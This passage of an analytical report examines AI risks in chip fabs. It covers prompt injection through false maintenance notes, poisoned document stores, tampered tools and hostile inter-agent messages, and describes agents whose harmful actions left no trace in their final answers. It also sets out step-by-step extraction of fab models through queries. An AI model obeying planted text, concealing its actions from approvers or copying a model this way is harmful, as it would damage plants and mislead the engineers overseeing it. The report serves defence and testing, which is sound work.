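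| 3. The agent names a cause | It reports that the chamber is running cold | Require a measurement, since heater power or a second thermometer would show a normal temperature |
| 4. The agent proposes a recipe change | It asks for 6 °C more | Cap each change at, say, 2 °C, and simulate the result |
| 5. An engineer approves | The engineer sees a tidy summary about a replaced sensor | Show the note itself, its author and any readings that contradict it |
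| 6. The chamber runs the new recipe | The thickness looks right | Run a test wafer first and measure film stress as well as thickness |
| 7. The agent files the case as solved | The same remedy comes up for other chambers | Store a case only after an engineer has confirmed the cause |

A deliberately false note in the log could also mislead an engineer reading it without an agent, so this kind of deception is not new. An agent may make it more effective, because it can search the notes on every chamber in seconds and change a recipe based on a false one before anyone has looked at the machine.

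### How often planted text works

Strictly speaking, prompt injection is an instruction to the model, such as to leave a warning out of its summary. The note in the example contains only a false statement and a plausible recommendation, so a filter that searches for commands would not flag it.

Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, tested both kinds of text on industrial paperwork. They wrote synthetic documents for six tasks, including a maintenance task in which a model turned sensor logs and technicians' notes into work orders. They planted text either in the source document or at the end of the prompt, and 65.1 per cent of 3,000 attempts succeeded. In the maintenance task, planted false facts succeeded 97 per cent of the time. Orders to ignore the original instructions succeeded 58 per cent of the time, and attempts to suppress information 27 per cent.

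Attack success depended most on the choice of model. Attacks succeeded 84 to 90 per cent of the time on three small open models, 55.8 per cent on GPT-4o and 10.7 per cent on a Claude Sonnet model. No order to override its instructions worked on Claude, but false facts still succeeded against it in 45 per cent of attempts. Attack text in the source document, where the false maintenance note would be, succeeded less often (57.0 per cent) than attack text at the end of the prompt (73.2 per cent).

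A fab would probably see lower success rates. Four of the five models date from 2023 or 2024, and the researchers added no defences. They also counted successes by searching the output for known markers, so they may have included some cases where a model quoted the false text only to warn about it. But better models will not entirely solve the problem of false facts, because nothing in the text of a well-written note shows that it is untrue. Watson and colleagues recommend comparing several sources, which in a fab would include the machine's own readings.

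The larger tests use office and software tasks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. The scenarios covered coding, computer use and tasks such as email, shopping and finance. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did the harmful thing and its final answer gave no sign of it. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

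Even a 0.5 per cent success rate is not safe if an attacker can keep trying. Successes in the competition rose roughly in step with attempts, and an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 140 tries at a steady 0.5 per cent, or eight tries at 8.5 per cent. A maintenance log with 140 strange notes would attract attention, but an attacker could test notes on the same commercial model elsewhere and plant only the one that worked. Those tests would be less reliable without the fab's prompts and tools. Dziemian and colleagues also gave their attackers more information than most would have, including the conversation so far and the exact action to trigger, so they regard their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

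Newer models are sometimes much harder to attack. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports Anthropic's figures for attacks through web pages, which succeeded in 49.36 per cent of scenarios with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.29 per cent with Sonnet 4.6. These figures are not comparable with the competition's rates per attempt, because the attacker could try many variations on each scenario. Newer models are not always the hardest to attack, though. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of general agent tasks, attacks compromised GPT-5 in 26.3 per cent of runs and GPT-5.4 in 12.6 per cent, but the much smaller GPT-5-Nano in only 8.4 per cent.

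The test closest to plant operation, *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), put teams of five language-model agents in charge of a simulated nuclear control room and let an attacker send up to ten messages per session. The messages could come from an outsider, a false insider, a supplier or a compromised helper agent. An attack counted as successful only if the simulated plant lost one of six safety functions, such as controlling or cooling the reactor.

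| Test | Setting | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Watson and colleagues | Synthetic industrial documents | 65.1% of attempts; 10.7% to 89.7% by model |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Office, coding and computer-use tasks | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, by model |
| Anthropic's figures, quoted in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* | Web browsing | 49.36% of scenarios, then 1.29% one model version later |
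| *INFUSE* | General agent tasks | 19.6% of runs on average |
| Lee and colleagues | Simulated nuclear control room | 8.7% to 12.1% of 149 recorded sessions, by model |

### Poisoned document stores and memory

Many agents search a store of documents and add the closest matches to the model's input, so a planted document takes effect without retraining. Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which changing 0.1 per cent of a store produced the attacker's chosen answer to 70 per cent of the targeted questions. In a store of 20,000 maintenance notes, 0.1 per cent would be 20 notes.

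Another experiment they cite used a hidden trigger, much like the one in the chip-layout attack. The planted records were retrieved only when a question contained the trigger, and the attack then succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time. Both results come from general benchmarks with older models, and the attackers wrote their text so that the search would find it. A fab's search engine may be harder to manipulate if it first filters by machine and date, as an engineer would.

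People who cannot edit any of an agent's files can still corrupt its memory. In a third experiment that Jiang and colleagues describe, the attacker only asked the agent questions, phrased so that the agent itself stored misleading records. This worked 76.8 per cent of the time on average. In a fab, an ordinary user of a shared diagnostic agent could therefore leave a false lesson in its memory for the next shift.

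*VPEvolve* would make it harder to plant a false lesson, although its design is meant to stop old lessons from misleading the system as the recipe changes. Each lesson is stored with the conditions in which it held, the trials that support it and any counterexamples. A planted lesson without trials would stand out, and a forged trial would have to agree with the tool's own measurements. The false temperature remedy would still get in, because the fab's thickness measurements really did improve after the change. A lesson needs evidence about the cause as well as the result, such as a reading from a second thermometer.

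### Tampered tools

Agents act through tools, such as a database search, a calculation or a command to a machine. Jiang and colleagues group attacks on tool use by when they happen. While an agent is choosing a tool, an attacker can offer a false one whose description closely matches the request. Language models also sometimes invent names for software packages that do not exist. Because the same names recur, an attacker can publish harmful code under one of them. When the system loads the right tool, the tool's code or a component it depends on may have changed. When the tool runs, it may have far more authority than the task needs, so a misled agent can misuse a genuine tool.

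Hatami and colleagues describe a 2025 incident in which an update to an already approved email tool for agents secretly copied every message it processed to the attacker. The tool kept working, so its users had little reason to check it. A fab might face the same problem if an update to a supplier's tool for looking up thickness records made it return slightly altered values, which would have the same effect as a false sensor reading.

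A fab can defend itself better against harmful tools than against false text, because its agents need only a few tools and code can be checked for an exact match. It can limit agents to tools in its own register, approve a specific version of each and verify the tool's digital signature before it runs. Jiang and colleagues favour this kind of verification over asking a model whether a tool looks trustworthy. The check takes almost no time, but someone has to review every update before agents can use it, which will sometimes delay a useful fix.

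### Errors that pass between agents

The October 2026 tests by Köhle and colleagues in a simulated factory show how mistakes can spread, though they involved no attacker. The factory puts wooden blocks on plates, which travel between modules on a conveyor. The researchers compared a single agent controlling everything, a coordinator directing one specialist agent per module, and specialists sending messages to each other. All the agents used Gemma 4, an open model small enough to run on one workstation.

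Each arrangement tried each of nine orders ten times. The single agent and the group of equals each completed 93 per cent of its attempts, and the coordinated team completed 87 per cent. All the arrangements handled ordinary orders well, and nearly all the failures came from three faults that raised no alarm.

| Hidden fault | Single agent | Coordinator and specialists | Specialists as equals |
|---|---|---|---|
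| Every block in one module is defective | 100% | 20% | 90% |
| A module reports success but places no blocks | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| One stretch of conveyor reports success but does not move | 40% | 100% | 50% |

When every block was defective, the coordinator usually kept sending plates back and forth between assembly and inspection and never tried the other assembly module. Those runs timed out after about 17 minutes. When the conveyor was stuck, the group of peer agents often failed because no agent had complete information. An error can therefore persist because each agent accepts what its neighbour reports, and a deliberate falsehood would probably spread the same way.

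The group of equals also had a security weakness. Each agent received messages from the others in the same form as a user's instructions, with the sender's name in front, so anyone who took over one agent, or the message system between them, could in effect give orders to the others. Parts of the design would limit the damage. Each agent could write only to certain other agents and had tools only for its own module, and a separate program removed any operation that was physically impossible at that moment.

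Lee and colleagues tested hostile messages from a helper agent. When an attacker wrote new messages for each team and used the helper to push for a high-impact action, the plant lost a safety function in 28.1 per cent of sessions run by GPT-5.4 mini and 47.5 per cent of those run by Claude Haiku 4.5. With recorded messages, the rates for four models ranged from 5.9 to 23.5 per cent. The gap suggests that an attacker who adapts the messages does much better than one who reuses old ones, although the choice of recordings may explain part of it.

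Jiang and colleagues also describe how a planted instruction could spread from agent to agent, with each agent's output carrying it into the next one's input. This could happen through a fab's shift reports, which one agent writes and others read. Agents could instead pass confirmed facts and machine readings to each other as fixed fields with a named source, which would leave much less room for hidden instructions than free text.

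### Checking each proposal before it reaches the plant

*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, June 2026) presents a framework in which a language-model agent would help process plants, such as chemical works, recover from faults. The ordinary controllers keep running the process, and the model can only propose changes to their settings or to the plant's operating mode.

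The loop has two parts:

a = L(x, f, K, h)

z = V(x, a, K, M)

The language model proposes an action based on the plant's current state, the detected fault, stored knowledge about the plant and a record of why earlier proposals failed. A separate program, the validator, tests the action against the plant's state, the same knowledge and a model of how the plant behaves. The action reaches the plant only if the validator accepts it. Otherwise the reason goes into the record and the language model tries again. After a fixed number of failures, a conventional safety procedure takes over.

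The validator may check rules or run a simulation. A rule check tests whether the named equipment exists and whether the plant's rules allow the step. It is nearly instant and catches every violation that the rules describe, but it cannot predict what the process will do. A simulation copies the plant's state, applies the change to the copy and rejects it if the result is unsafe or never settles. It catches more but takes longer, so the system has time for fewer attempts.

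In the hypothetical case, a rule check would accept a 6 °C increase if the recipe's permitted range included it. A simulation might reject the increase, because it would start from the reported gas flow, which is normal, and the reported temperature, which is correct, and predict too thick a film. But if someone had copied the false claim of a sensor error into K as fact, the simulation would start 6 °C colder and accept the increase. The validator's knowledge therefore has to come from somewhere other than the notes the agent reads. Vyas and colleagues say that people must still review safety-critical information that software extracts from engineering documents, and they consider this preparation the main burden of the approach.

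Retries can also help an attacker. Precise feedback about which limit a proposal broke, and by how much, helps an agent working as intended find a workable answer, but it would also help a misled agent find the largest harmful change that the validator allows. Vyas and colleagues suggest stopping after repeated failures of the same kind, which would reduce both this risk and the cost. They report no performance figures, and they mention prompt injection as a credible threat but did not test it.

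Language models make less dependable validators than ordinary code. Lee and colleagues added a safety adviser, itself a language model, to teams that already had ten other safeguards. With GPT-5.4 mini, the plant lost a safety function in 15 of 72 sessions without the adviser and in 1 of 72 with it. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the count rose from 24 to 31 because the adviser approved many requests from impostors. That rise could be due to chance, so it is safer to conclude that the same defence worked very well with one model and did not help the other.

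The effect of the ten safeguards also depended on the model. They cut the success rate from 27.1 to 20.2 per cent for GPT-5.4 mini but barely changed it for Claude Haiku 4.5, at 36.4 and 38.5 per cent. Lee and colleagues suspect that Claude more often wrote its harmful decisions as unstructured prose, which the safeguards could not classify. Vyas and colleagues avoid that problem by accepting proposals only in a fixed format.

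A fab could also require several different models to agree. Of the 149 recorded attacks, 50 defeated at least one of four models but none defeated all four, so requiring all four to agree would in principle have blocked every attack. But an attacker who knew this would write messages aimed at all four models, and every decision would mean running all four.

### Permissions, recipe limits and approval

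**Narrow permissions** limit what a misled agent can reach. The agent in the example needs to read sensor traces and maintenance logs, but not to write recipes. CISA recommends sending plant data out to the AI system, so that it needs no standing connection into the plant, and recording the AI's actions under its own identity. These measures hardly slow a diagnosis, but they delay any recipe change that follows, because a person or another program has to enter it.

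**Hard recipe limits** are ranges that the machine's control software enforces whatever the agent requests. The check takes a fraction of a second. A limit of 2 °C per change would not stop three changes of 2 °C, so the software also has to limit the total change from the last engineer-approved recipe. Limits on each setting alone would miss harmful combinations, such as slightly less gas with slightly more heat. Hard limits also slow the response to a real fault that needs a larger correction, because the correction has to wait for an engineer.

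Validation takes more time, but fabs have some to spare between lots. At 100 seconds a wafer, one chamber needs about 42 minutes for a lot of 25, so a one-minute simulation could run while the previous lot finishes. Vyas and colleagues think that decisions with tens of seconds to spare can use a model in the cloud, while fast control loops should stay with conventional software. An agent that adjusted the recipe after every wafer would have much less time to validate each change.

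**Human approval** is the slowest. If an engineer takes 15 minutes to answer, the chamber could process nine wafers in that time. The fab must either run them on the old recipe or leave the chamber idle. Waiting does little harm when the old recipe is still good, as it is in most cases of slow drift.

Approval also works only if the engineer sees more than the agent's own account. Attackers in the NRT-Bench tests sometimes tried to manipulate the approval step. When they did so with fresh messages, the plant lost a safety function in 37.5 per cent of sessions with GPT-5.4 mini and 49.2 per cent with Claude Haiku 4.5. The approver in those tests was a simple program, so the figures are little evidence of how real engineers would respond. The competition gives a stronger reason for concern, because thousands of its successful attacks left no sign in the agent's final answer. Engineers should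 therefore see the source documents and live readings behind a proposal, and a log of what the agent did.

### The case that agents add little risk

The opposing argument starts from what agents in industry do now. *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 publications and found that 75 per cent described prototypes or early trials, while only eight (9.1 per cent) gave evidence of real deployment. The agents were most often meant to help users, monitor processes and improve them, and less often to control production directly. Companies do not publish everything they install, but these findings match what chipmakers have disclosed.

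An agent that only advises can't change a recipe. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026) describes one for the power sector that reads equipment logs for signs of attack. It can name only attacks from a set list, must cite the log entries that support its finding, and can recommend action but not take it. False log entries could still cause a false alarm or hide a real attack, and the agent couldn't name an attack outside the list. But it can't damage the plant directly, and an engineer can check the entries it cites.

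An agent that acts within fixed limits is similar to run-to-run control, which fabs already accept. If both can adjust the same setting over the same range, a single change by the agent can do no more damage than one by a misled controller. The risk grows if the agent can change several settings together or has a wider range than the controller.

Agents may also find faults that fixed rules miss. In Köhle and colleagues' factory, a module reported success without placing any blocks, and a check of its status messages alone would have missed the fault. The agents compared its reports with the inspection results and moved the work elsewhere. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) uses an agent on machines that process long rolls of material. A statistical threshold detects that performance has slipped. The agent then evaluates possible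 causes, including worn bearings and drifting sensors, and separates those that a new setting can correct from those that need a repair. In the hypothetical case, an agent like this might have detected that heater power was normal and treated the note as suspect.

This is a strong argument for advisory agents if engineers check the evidence, but a weaker one if they act on the summary alone. The false temperature note would do the same damage through an adviser if the engineer trusted the advice. An agent that can only read can also leak confidential information. In one of Watson and colleagues' tests, Claude recognised a suspicious passage and recommended a review, but its warning repeated the confidential reference number that the attacker was after.

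Limiting what an agent can do removes most of the danger. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and its international partners advise organisations to introduce agents in stages and use them only for low-risk tasks. CISA is stricter about plants, saying that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

A fab can test its own agent before giving it more freedom. Vyas and colleagues recommend replaying a set of recorded faults each time the language model changes, and judging the new version by how many of its proposals pass the validator. The fab could add planted notes, altered manuals and false messages from other agents to that set, and widen the agent's permissions only if the results stayed good across versions.

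## Can a fab's know-how be copied through a model's outputs?

Anyone who can choose a simple model's inputs can copy it exactly with a few queries. A neural network takes hundreds or thousands of queries, and a person who can only watch production data learns much less from each output. No one appears to have published an experiment that tried this on a fab's process or metrology model. The convicted chip-industry thieves discussed below got their information from colleagues and files, not through queries.

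### What a rival would want

A rival would most want to know how machine settings affect results, such as how many nanometres of film an extra degree adds. A fab learns this from years of test wafers. The rival would also want the process limits beyond which a film cracks or a line breaks, and the defect signatures that link a pattern on a wafer to a faulty machine. Virtual metrology models and defect classifiers contain much of this knowledge. SEMI counts process recipes, metrology parameters and yield models among the most valuable data in the technology economy.

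Model extraction in the strict sense copies only a model's behaviour, whereas model inversion tries to recover its training data, such as the sensor traces of past wafers. Inferring a recipe means using a model to search for the settings that would give a wanted result. Stealing the model's file from a server is ordinary theft, which *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) treats as a separate problem.

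Engineers legitimately run models backwards, from a desired result to a recipe. *Forward and Inverse Virtual Metrology for Phototransistor Gain* (2026) describes a model that predicts how strongly a light-sensitive transistor amplifies, which the researchers then use to look for better recipes. A copied model would give a rival the same tool. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that an attacker can study a copy offline, without the original's access controls and usage limits, and use it to prepare other attacks, such as false sensor readings.

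### Eleven queries for a linear model

Suppose a virtual metrology model predicts film thickness from 10 inputs, such as temperature, pressure and gas flow:

y = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀

The model has 11 unknowns, the ten coefficients w and the constant b. An attacker who can enter any values sends one normal set of inputs, then ten more queries that each raise a different input by one unit. The resulting change in the prediction equals that input's coefficient. If one extra degree moves the prediction from 100 to 100.76 nanometres, the temperature coefficient is 0.76. Once the attacker has all ten coefficients, they can multiply each by its input in the first query and subtract the total from the first prediction to get the constant.

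Rounding the model's answers slows extraction but does not stop it. Suppose the model rounds to 0.1 nanometres. Each answer may be off by up to 0.05, so the difference between two answers may be off by up to 0.1. If a one-degree change gives a reported rise of 0.8, the attacker knows only that the coefficient lies between 0.7 and 0.9. But if a ten-degree change gives a reported rise of 7.6, the range narrows to between 0.75 and 0.77.

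An attacker can get even more precision by searching for the temperature at which the rounded answer changes from 100.0 to 100.1, because the unrounded prediction there must be 100.05. Each query halves the range that could contain that temperature, so ten queries narrow it about a thousandfold.

The copied equation does not reveal the fab's recipe, because countless combinations of ten settings give a 100-nanometre film. An attacker could narrow the possibilities by also copying the models for film stress and uniformity, or by learning the usual range of each input.

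How much a partner can learn also depends on the units of the inputs. Many virtual metrology studies publish only normalised inputs, for example as distances from the average, and withhold the actual recipe values. A partner who sees only normalised inputs gets coefficients in those units and can't convert them to degrees without knowing the average and the spread. If the partner can enter degrees and the software normalises them internally, the coefficients come out in degrees and normalisation no longer protects the recipe values.

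### Neural networks and production data

A neural network with 10 inputs, one layer of 20 internal units and one output has 241 unknowns, compared with 11 for a linear model with the same inputs. Its response is also curved, so one extra degree may have a different effect at 400 °C than at 420 °C, and the attacker has to sample many combinations of settings. The equations have no simple solution, so the attacker gradually adjusts a copy until it fits the collected answers, but it can still differ from the original at other settings.

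Real models can be far larger. One minute of recording for Intel's deposition model contains 18,000 numbers per wafer.

An attacker who sees only production data cannot choose the inputs, and a healthy chamber keeps them close to their targets. If the temperature varied by about 0.2 °C from wafer to wafer, independently of the other inputs, 100 wafers with predictions rounded to 0.1 nanometres would still be enough to estimate its coefficient to within about 0.015 nanometres per degree. In a real chamber, though, a hotter wafer usually goes with more heater power. If the two had a correlation of 0.99, the uncertainty would be about seven times larger, and the attacker would need about 50 times as many wafers for the same precision.

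The volume of data might partly compensate. A chamber that processes a wafer every 100 seconds without a break produces 864 pairs of inputs and predictions a day, and an attacker could collect them without sending a query. A copy trained on these pairs could predict ordinary wafers well, but it would learn little about the process limits, because production normally stays away from them. An attacker who gets the predictions without the matching inputs cannot build this kind of copy.

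### What experiments have found

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues gave the first broad demonstration of model extraction against commercial services in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). They trained models on public data in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, a machine-learning company, and copied them through the ordinary query interface. Two-class models based on a weighted sum, which are similar to the linear example, took 41 queries on average to copy when the service returned exact probabilities. Copying one model on Amazon's service took 1,485 queries and two and a half minutes, and cost about 15 cents.

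They also copied a small neural network with 2,225 unknowns. After 1,112 queries the copy matched the original on 98.17 per cent of test cases, and after 11,125 queries on 99.96 per cent. Each answer gave probabilities for five classes, whereas a virtual metrology model returns one number. If accuracy depends on the total number of values returned, the network with 241 unknowns would need roughly 600 queries for a close copy and 6,000 for a nearly perfect one. This estimate is rough, since matching a class is easier than matching a thickness.

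Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests, would reveal process limits most directly. A tree that predicts thickness might contain a test such as "is the pressure above 4 torr?", and the attack finds these thresholds one by one. Tramèr and colleagues recovered a tree that predicts a number and has 155 end points in 7,390 queries when they could leave some inputs blank, and in 31,956 when they had to fill in every one. Rounding the confidence scores had no effect on the attack against such trees, because each end point had a distinct prediction.

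In 2016, researchers suspected that ensembles such as random forests, which average many trees, would be harder to copy. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) casts doubt on this with an attack that recovers forests exactly. The number of queries it needs grows much more slowly than the forest. On one dataset, a forest ten times larger took only about 2.4 times as many queries.

That attack relies on counterfactual explanations, which describe the smallest change to an input that would change the model's answer. An explanation such as "This wafer would have passed at a slightly lower pressure" is useful to fab engineers, but it also reveals where a process limit lies. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) shows that a small number of targeted queries of this kind can recover a linear model's exact parameters.

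*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that exploit explanations, gives examples of how many queries explanations can save an attacker. One attack copied a small medical model in 100 queries by using scores that showed how much each input contributed, but it gained nothing from pixel-level explanations of images. Another attack, on an image network, used the model's gradients and needed 2.5 million queries, while an earlier method without them needed 20 million. These results conflict with the advice of security researchers quoted by Semiconductor Engineering, who recommend explanations as a defence because they think explanations make it harder to infer a chip's design from a model's output. Explanations still help engineers catch poisoned or mistaken models, so a fab has reason to show them to its own staff and withhold them from partners.

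#### Training data

Some models store part of their training data. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a handwriting classifier whose formula contained 20 of its training images, and recovered recognisable versions of them with about 5,000 queries. When the classifier used all 1,257 training images, a smaller attack recovered only what looked like an average image for each digit. Support vector regression, a method for predicting numbers, also stores some of its training examples, and *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* mentions an earlier attack on it. If a fab used it for virtual metrology, the stored examples would be sensor readings from real wafers, and a good copy could bring a rival close to the recipe.

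Most neural networks do not store examples this way. Xie and colleagues reconstructed a chip layout from a trained network only roughly, even with the inside information they allowed themselves. Their reconstruction showed the positions of all six large blocks but also included three blocks that did not exist. They noted, though, that a rival might profit from a small part of a design.

#### The nearest chip-industry test

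Xie and colleagues' extraction experiment comes closest to testing a fab model, though its target was a chip-design model that predicted where a layout's wiring would become congested. They trained the model on 40 per cent of their 7,131 layouts. Then, acting as the attacker, they took a different 40 per cent, about 2,850 layouts, for which they had no correct answers. They collected the model's predictions for these layouts and trained a copy on those predictions alone.

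The original model had an AUC of 0.806 and the copy 0.796, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. A model trained only on correct answers for 10 per cent of the layouts scored 0.765. When the attacker combined those answers with the original's predictions, the resulting model scored 0.811, slightly higher than the original.

The attack saves a design company a great deal of work, because computing one correct answer for a large layout can take more than a day. A rival fab would save less, since it can measure its own wafers, and another fab's virtual metrology model describes that fab's chambers, which age and drift. The model's broad relationships, such as which gas flow matters most, would stay useful longer than its exact predictions.

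| Target | What the attacker received | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class weighted-sum models (Tramèr and colleagues) | Exact probabilities | 41 on average | Exact copies |
| The same type of model | Class labels only | 2,050 on average | Close copies |
| Small neural network (Tramèr and colleagues) | Exact probabilities | 11,125 | 99.96% agreement |
| Congestion model (Xie and colleagues) | Predictions for the attacker's own layouts | About 2,850 | AUC 0.796, against 0.806 |
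| Image network (*SoK*) | Probabilities and gradient explanations | 2.5 million | 81% accuracy |

#### Distillation of language models

The largest known extraction campaigns target language models. They use distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers normally use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but a competitor can use it to copy another company's. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) attributes more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax.

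According to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), six Chinese companies have taken billions of tokens (pieces of text) from American models since at least late 2024. China has rejected such accusations. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) describes people who extracted its models' private reasoning by manipulating conversations, without breaking any encryption or entering a database.

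These campaigns show that companies will pay for millions of queries when the target is valuable enough. They are less informative about virtual metrology, whose models are much smaller and closed to the public. OpenAI's case is more relevant to a fab that lets a supplier question a language-model agent. If the agent reads confidential recipes and is supposed to share only its conclusion, a skilful questioner may get it to reveal the rest without copying any model.

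### Thieves have taken information directly

The court record supports the sceptics, who argue that attackers have easier options. A former engineer in a yield unit at TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, took a marketing job at Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary, which sells equipment to TSMC. According to prosecutors cited in Taipei Times' *Offenders sentenced up to 10 years for spying on TSMC* (2026), he repeatedly asked two engineers still at TSMC for confidential information from late 2023 to the first half of 2025. Prosecutors said the people involved photographed and reproduced the material, which included trade secrets about etching equipment for TSMC's 2-nanometre process, so that Tokyo Electron could evaluate and improve its own machines.

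TSMC found irregularities during an internal investigation and reported them in July 2025, and six people had been arrested by early August (Fortune, 2025). On 30 July 2026 Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld the former engineer's ten-year sentence, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*. Three other former TSMC employees received two to six years. The court ordered Tokyo Electron's subsidiary to pay NT$150 million (about US$4.6 million), two-thirds of it to TSMC. Investigators found TSMC secrets in the subsidiary's cloud storage. Tokyo Electron said it had found no evidence that the 2-nanometre technology reached third parties.

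In a similar earlier case, the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC pleaded guilty in a US court in 2020 to stealing trade secrets from Micron. Engineers it had hired from Micron had brought confidential memory-chip information with them.

These thieves would have gained less from a model's outputs than from photographs of documents. A photograph gives the actual values without any mathematics, and download controls do not prevent it. A copied model gives only approximate relationships for one process step.

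Court cases are a biased sample, however, because they include only thefts that someone noticed. Files and messages leave evidence that prosecutors can use, but a partner who saves predictions it has permission to see may leave none. The TSMC case also suggests that suppliers might want to copy know-how this way. The company that received the secrets was a supplier seeking orders, and suppliers often have legitimate access to a fab's data.

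### Who could use the query route

Equipment suppliers are the most plausible parties to copy a fab's model. They know which sensor signals matter on their own machines, and may have an identical machine on which to test a copy. Remote diagnostics can show them the model's inputs and predictions together. SEMI says suppliers often have more access privileges than they need, and that fabs often see little of how suppliers use them.

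A chip designer may be able to submit layouts to a foundry's model and learn which shapes are likely to print badly. Customers usually cannot choose a chamber's temperature, but designers draw their own layouts, so they can vary them freely to probe the limits of what the foundry can make. A customer of two foundries could pass one's limits to the other.

**Partners in shared analytics** see data from many machines, but usually only the data that production generates. They would learn most if the shared system let them ask what would happen at different settings.

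An employee who can query a model but not download it could also copy the fab's know-how through the model's outputs. An intruder who already controls the model server has little reason to do this, because copying the model file is quicker.

### What the controls cost engineers

Limiting access is the most effective defense, because a person who cannot see both a model's inputs and its answers cannot copy it by querying it. A fab can give a supplier predictions for the supplier's own machines only, and close the account when a repair ends. These limits cause delays, because a supplier's engineer who needs to compare two chambers must ask for permission, perhaps while a machine stands idle.

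Query quotas cannot protect the linear model, because any useful quota allows the 11 queries needed to copy it. They help more with neural networks. If the estimates above are right, the network with 241 unknowns would take about 24 days to copy closely at 25 what-if queries a day, and 240 days to copy almost perfectly. A quota has to exempt the predictions that production needs, so it doesn't stop a partner who sees the whole production stream from copying the model.

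Attackers can also spread queries over many accounts. Anthropic's figures work out at about 670 exchanges per fraudulent account, which is within what an ordinary busy user might send. A fab can prevent this better than a public service can, because it issues accounts to named people and can set one quota for a whole supplier. But an engineer tuning a recipe may need hundreds of what-if queries in an afternoon, so a strict limit would obstruct the work for which the fab built the model. (Quotas also protect a model server against overload, which is a separate problem.)

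Where people need only an indication, the model can give coarser outputs with little loss of accuracy. If its typical error is 0.53 nanometres, rounding predictions to the nearest 0.5 nanometres would raise the error to only about 0.55 nanometres. It would also make the attacker's one-unit test five times less precise than rounding to 0.1 nanometres would. An attacker could recover that precision with larger input changes or more queries.

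Reporting only whether a wafer passes is a stronger defence. In Tramèr and colleagues' tests, copying a two-class model from class labels alone took about fifty times as many queries as copying it from more detailed outputs. For neural networks, an average of 108,200 label-only queries gave copies that agreed with the original 99.16 per cent of the time. Run-to-run control needs the actual thickness, so a fab could send the number to the controller and only a pass or fail to partners. An engineer at a partner company would then find it harder to explain a slow drift.

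Query monitoring can look for the pattern of the 11-query attack, which changes one input at a time. It can also flag settings that no machine would use. Engineers run similar tests when they study a process, so the monitor would sometimes flag legitimate work, and someone would have to ask the engineer about it.

Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes a method that monitoring cannot stop, in which buyers obtain logs of conversations that legitimate customers have already had. In a fab, a supplier could likewise collect old reports from several colleagues without sending a query.

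The NSA, CISA and FBI also advise AI companies to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation. This would be dangerous in a fab, because an engineer wrongly suspected by the monitor, or a controller that received an altered thickness value, would be working from false readings. Blocking the account is safer.

On-site hosting removes the public interface and keeps the model away from distant partners, but it also puts the model file within reach of insiders. The fab has to maintain and update the model itself, and a supplier cannot easily compare results across customers. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) adds that an attacker without query access may turn to side channels, which are unintended physical or computational leaks from the system running the model. Exploiting them is harder than persuading a colleague to take photographs,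 and far harder than sending queries.

A fab can share a useful model trained on synthetic data instead of its real records. In *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation*, Lee, Wilson and colleagues (2026) started with 505 electron-microscope images of a smart-card chip. They trained one network to invent new layouts and another to turn the layouts into realistic images, producing 5,000 synthetic layout-image pairs. A model trained only on these pairs outlined the structures in real images better than one trained on 350 real images. The owner could give this model to an outside laboratory, and an attacker who recovered its training data would find layouts that do not match the chip's wiring.

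The method suits images, where the secret is the particular layout and the model needs only the general appearance. A fab could probably use it for defect classifiers if the defect patterns were not secret. It suits virtual metrology much less, because there the secret is the relationship between settings and thickness. Synthetic wafers that preserved that relationship would reveal it, and a model trained on wafers without it could not predict thickness.

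## Does overloading the AI stop production?

Overloading the AI probably won't stop production for the first few hours, because a fab can run most steps on stored recipes, ordinary control software and physical measurements. Overload does more damage when wafers are already waiting under a time limit, or when a decision is due within seconds. Researchers have measured how far attackers can slow AI models in laboratories and on commercial services, but not in fabs. The evidence on lost production comes from malware that disabled ordinary computers.

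### How a fab could lose its AI

An attacker, or a colleague with a badly written script, can flood a model server with more requests than it can answer. A few inputs designed to need a lot of computing can have the same effect without unusual traffic. An agent can get stuck in a loop and use up capacity that other software needs. A shared server can break down, and an outside AI service can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the fab. Ordinary malware can disable the server, the network or the machines themselves. (False machine status also slows a fab, but by misleading the scheduling software.)

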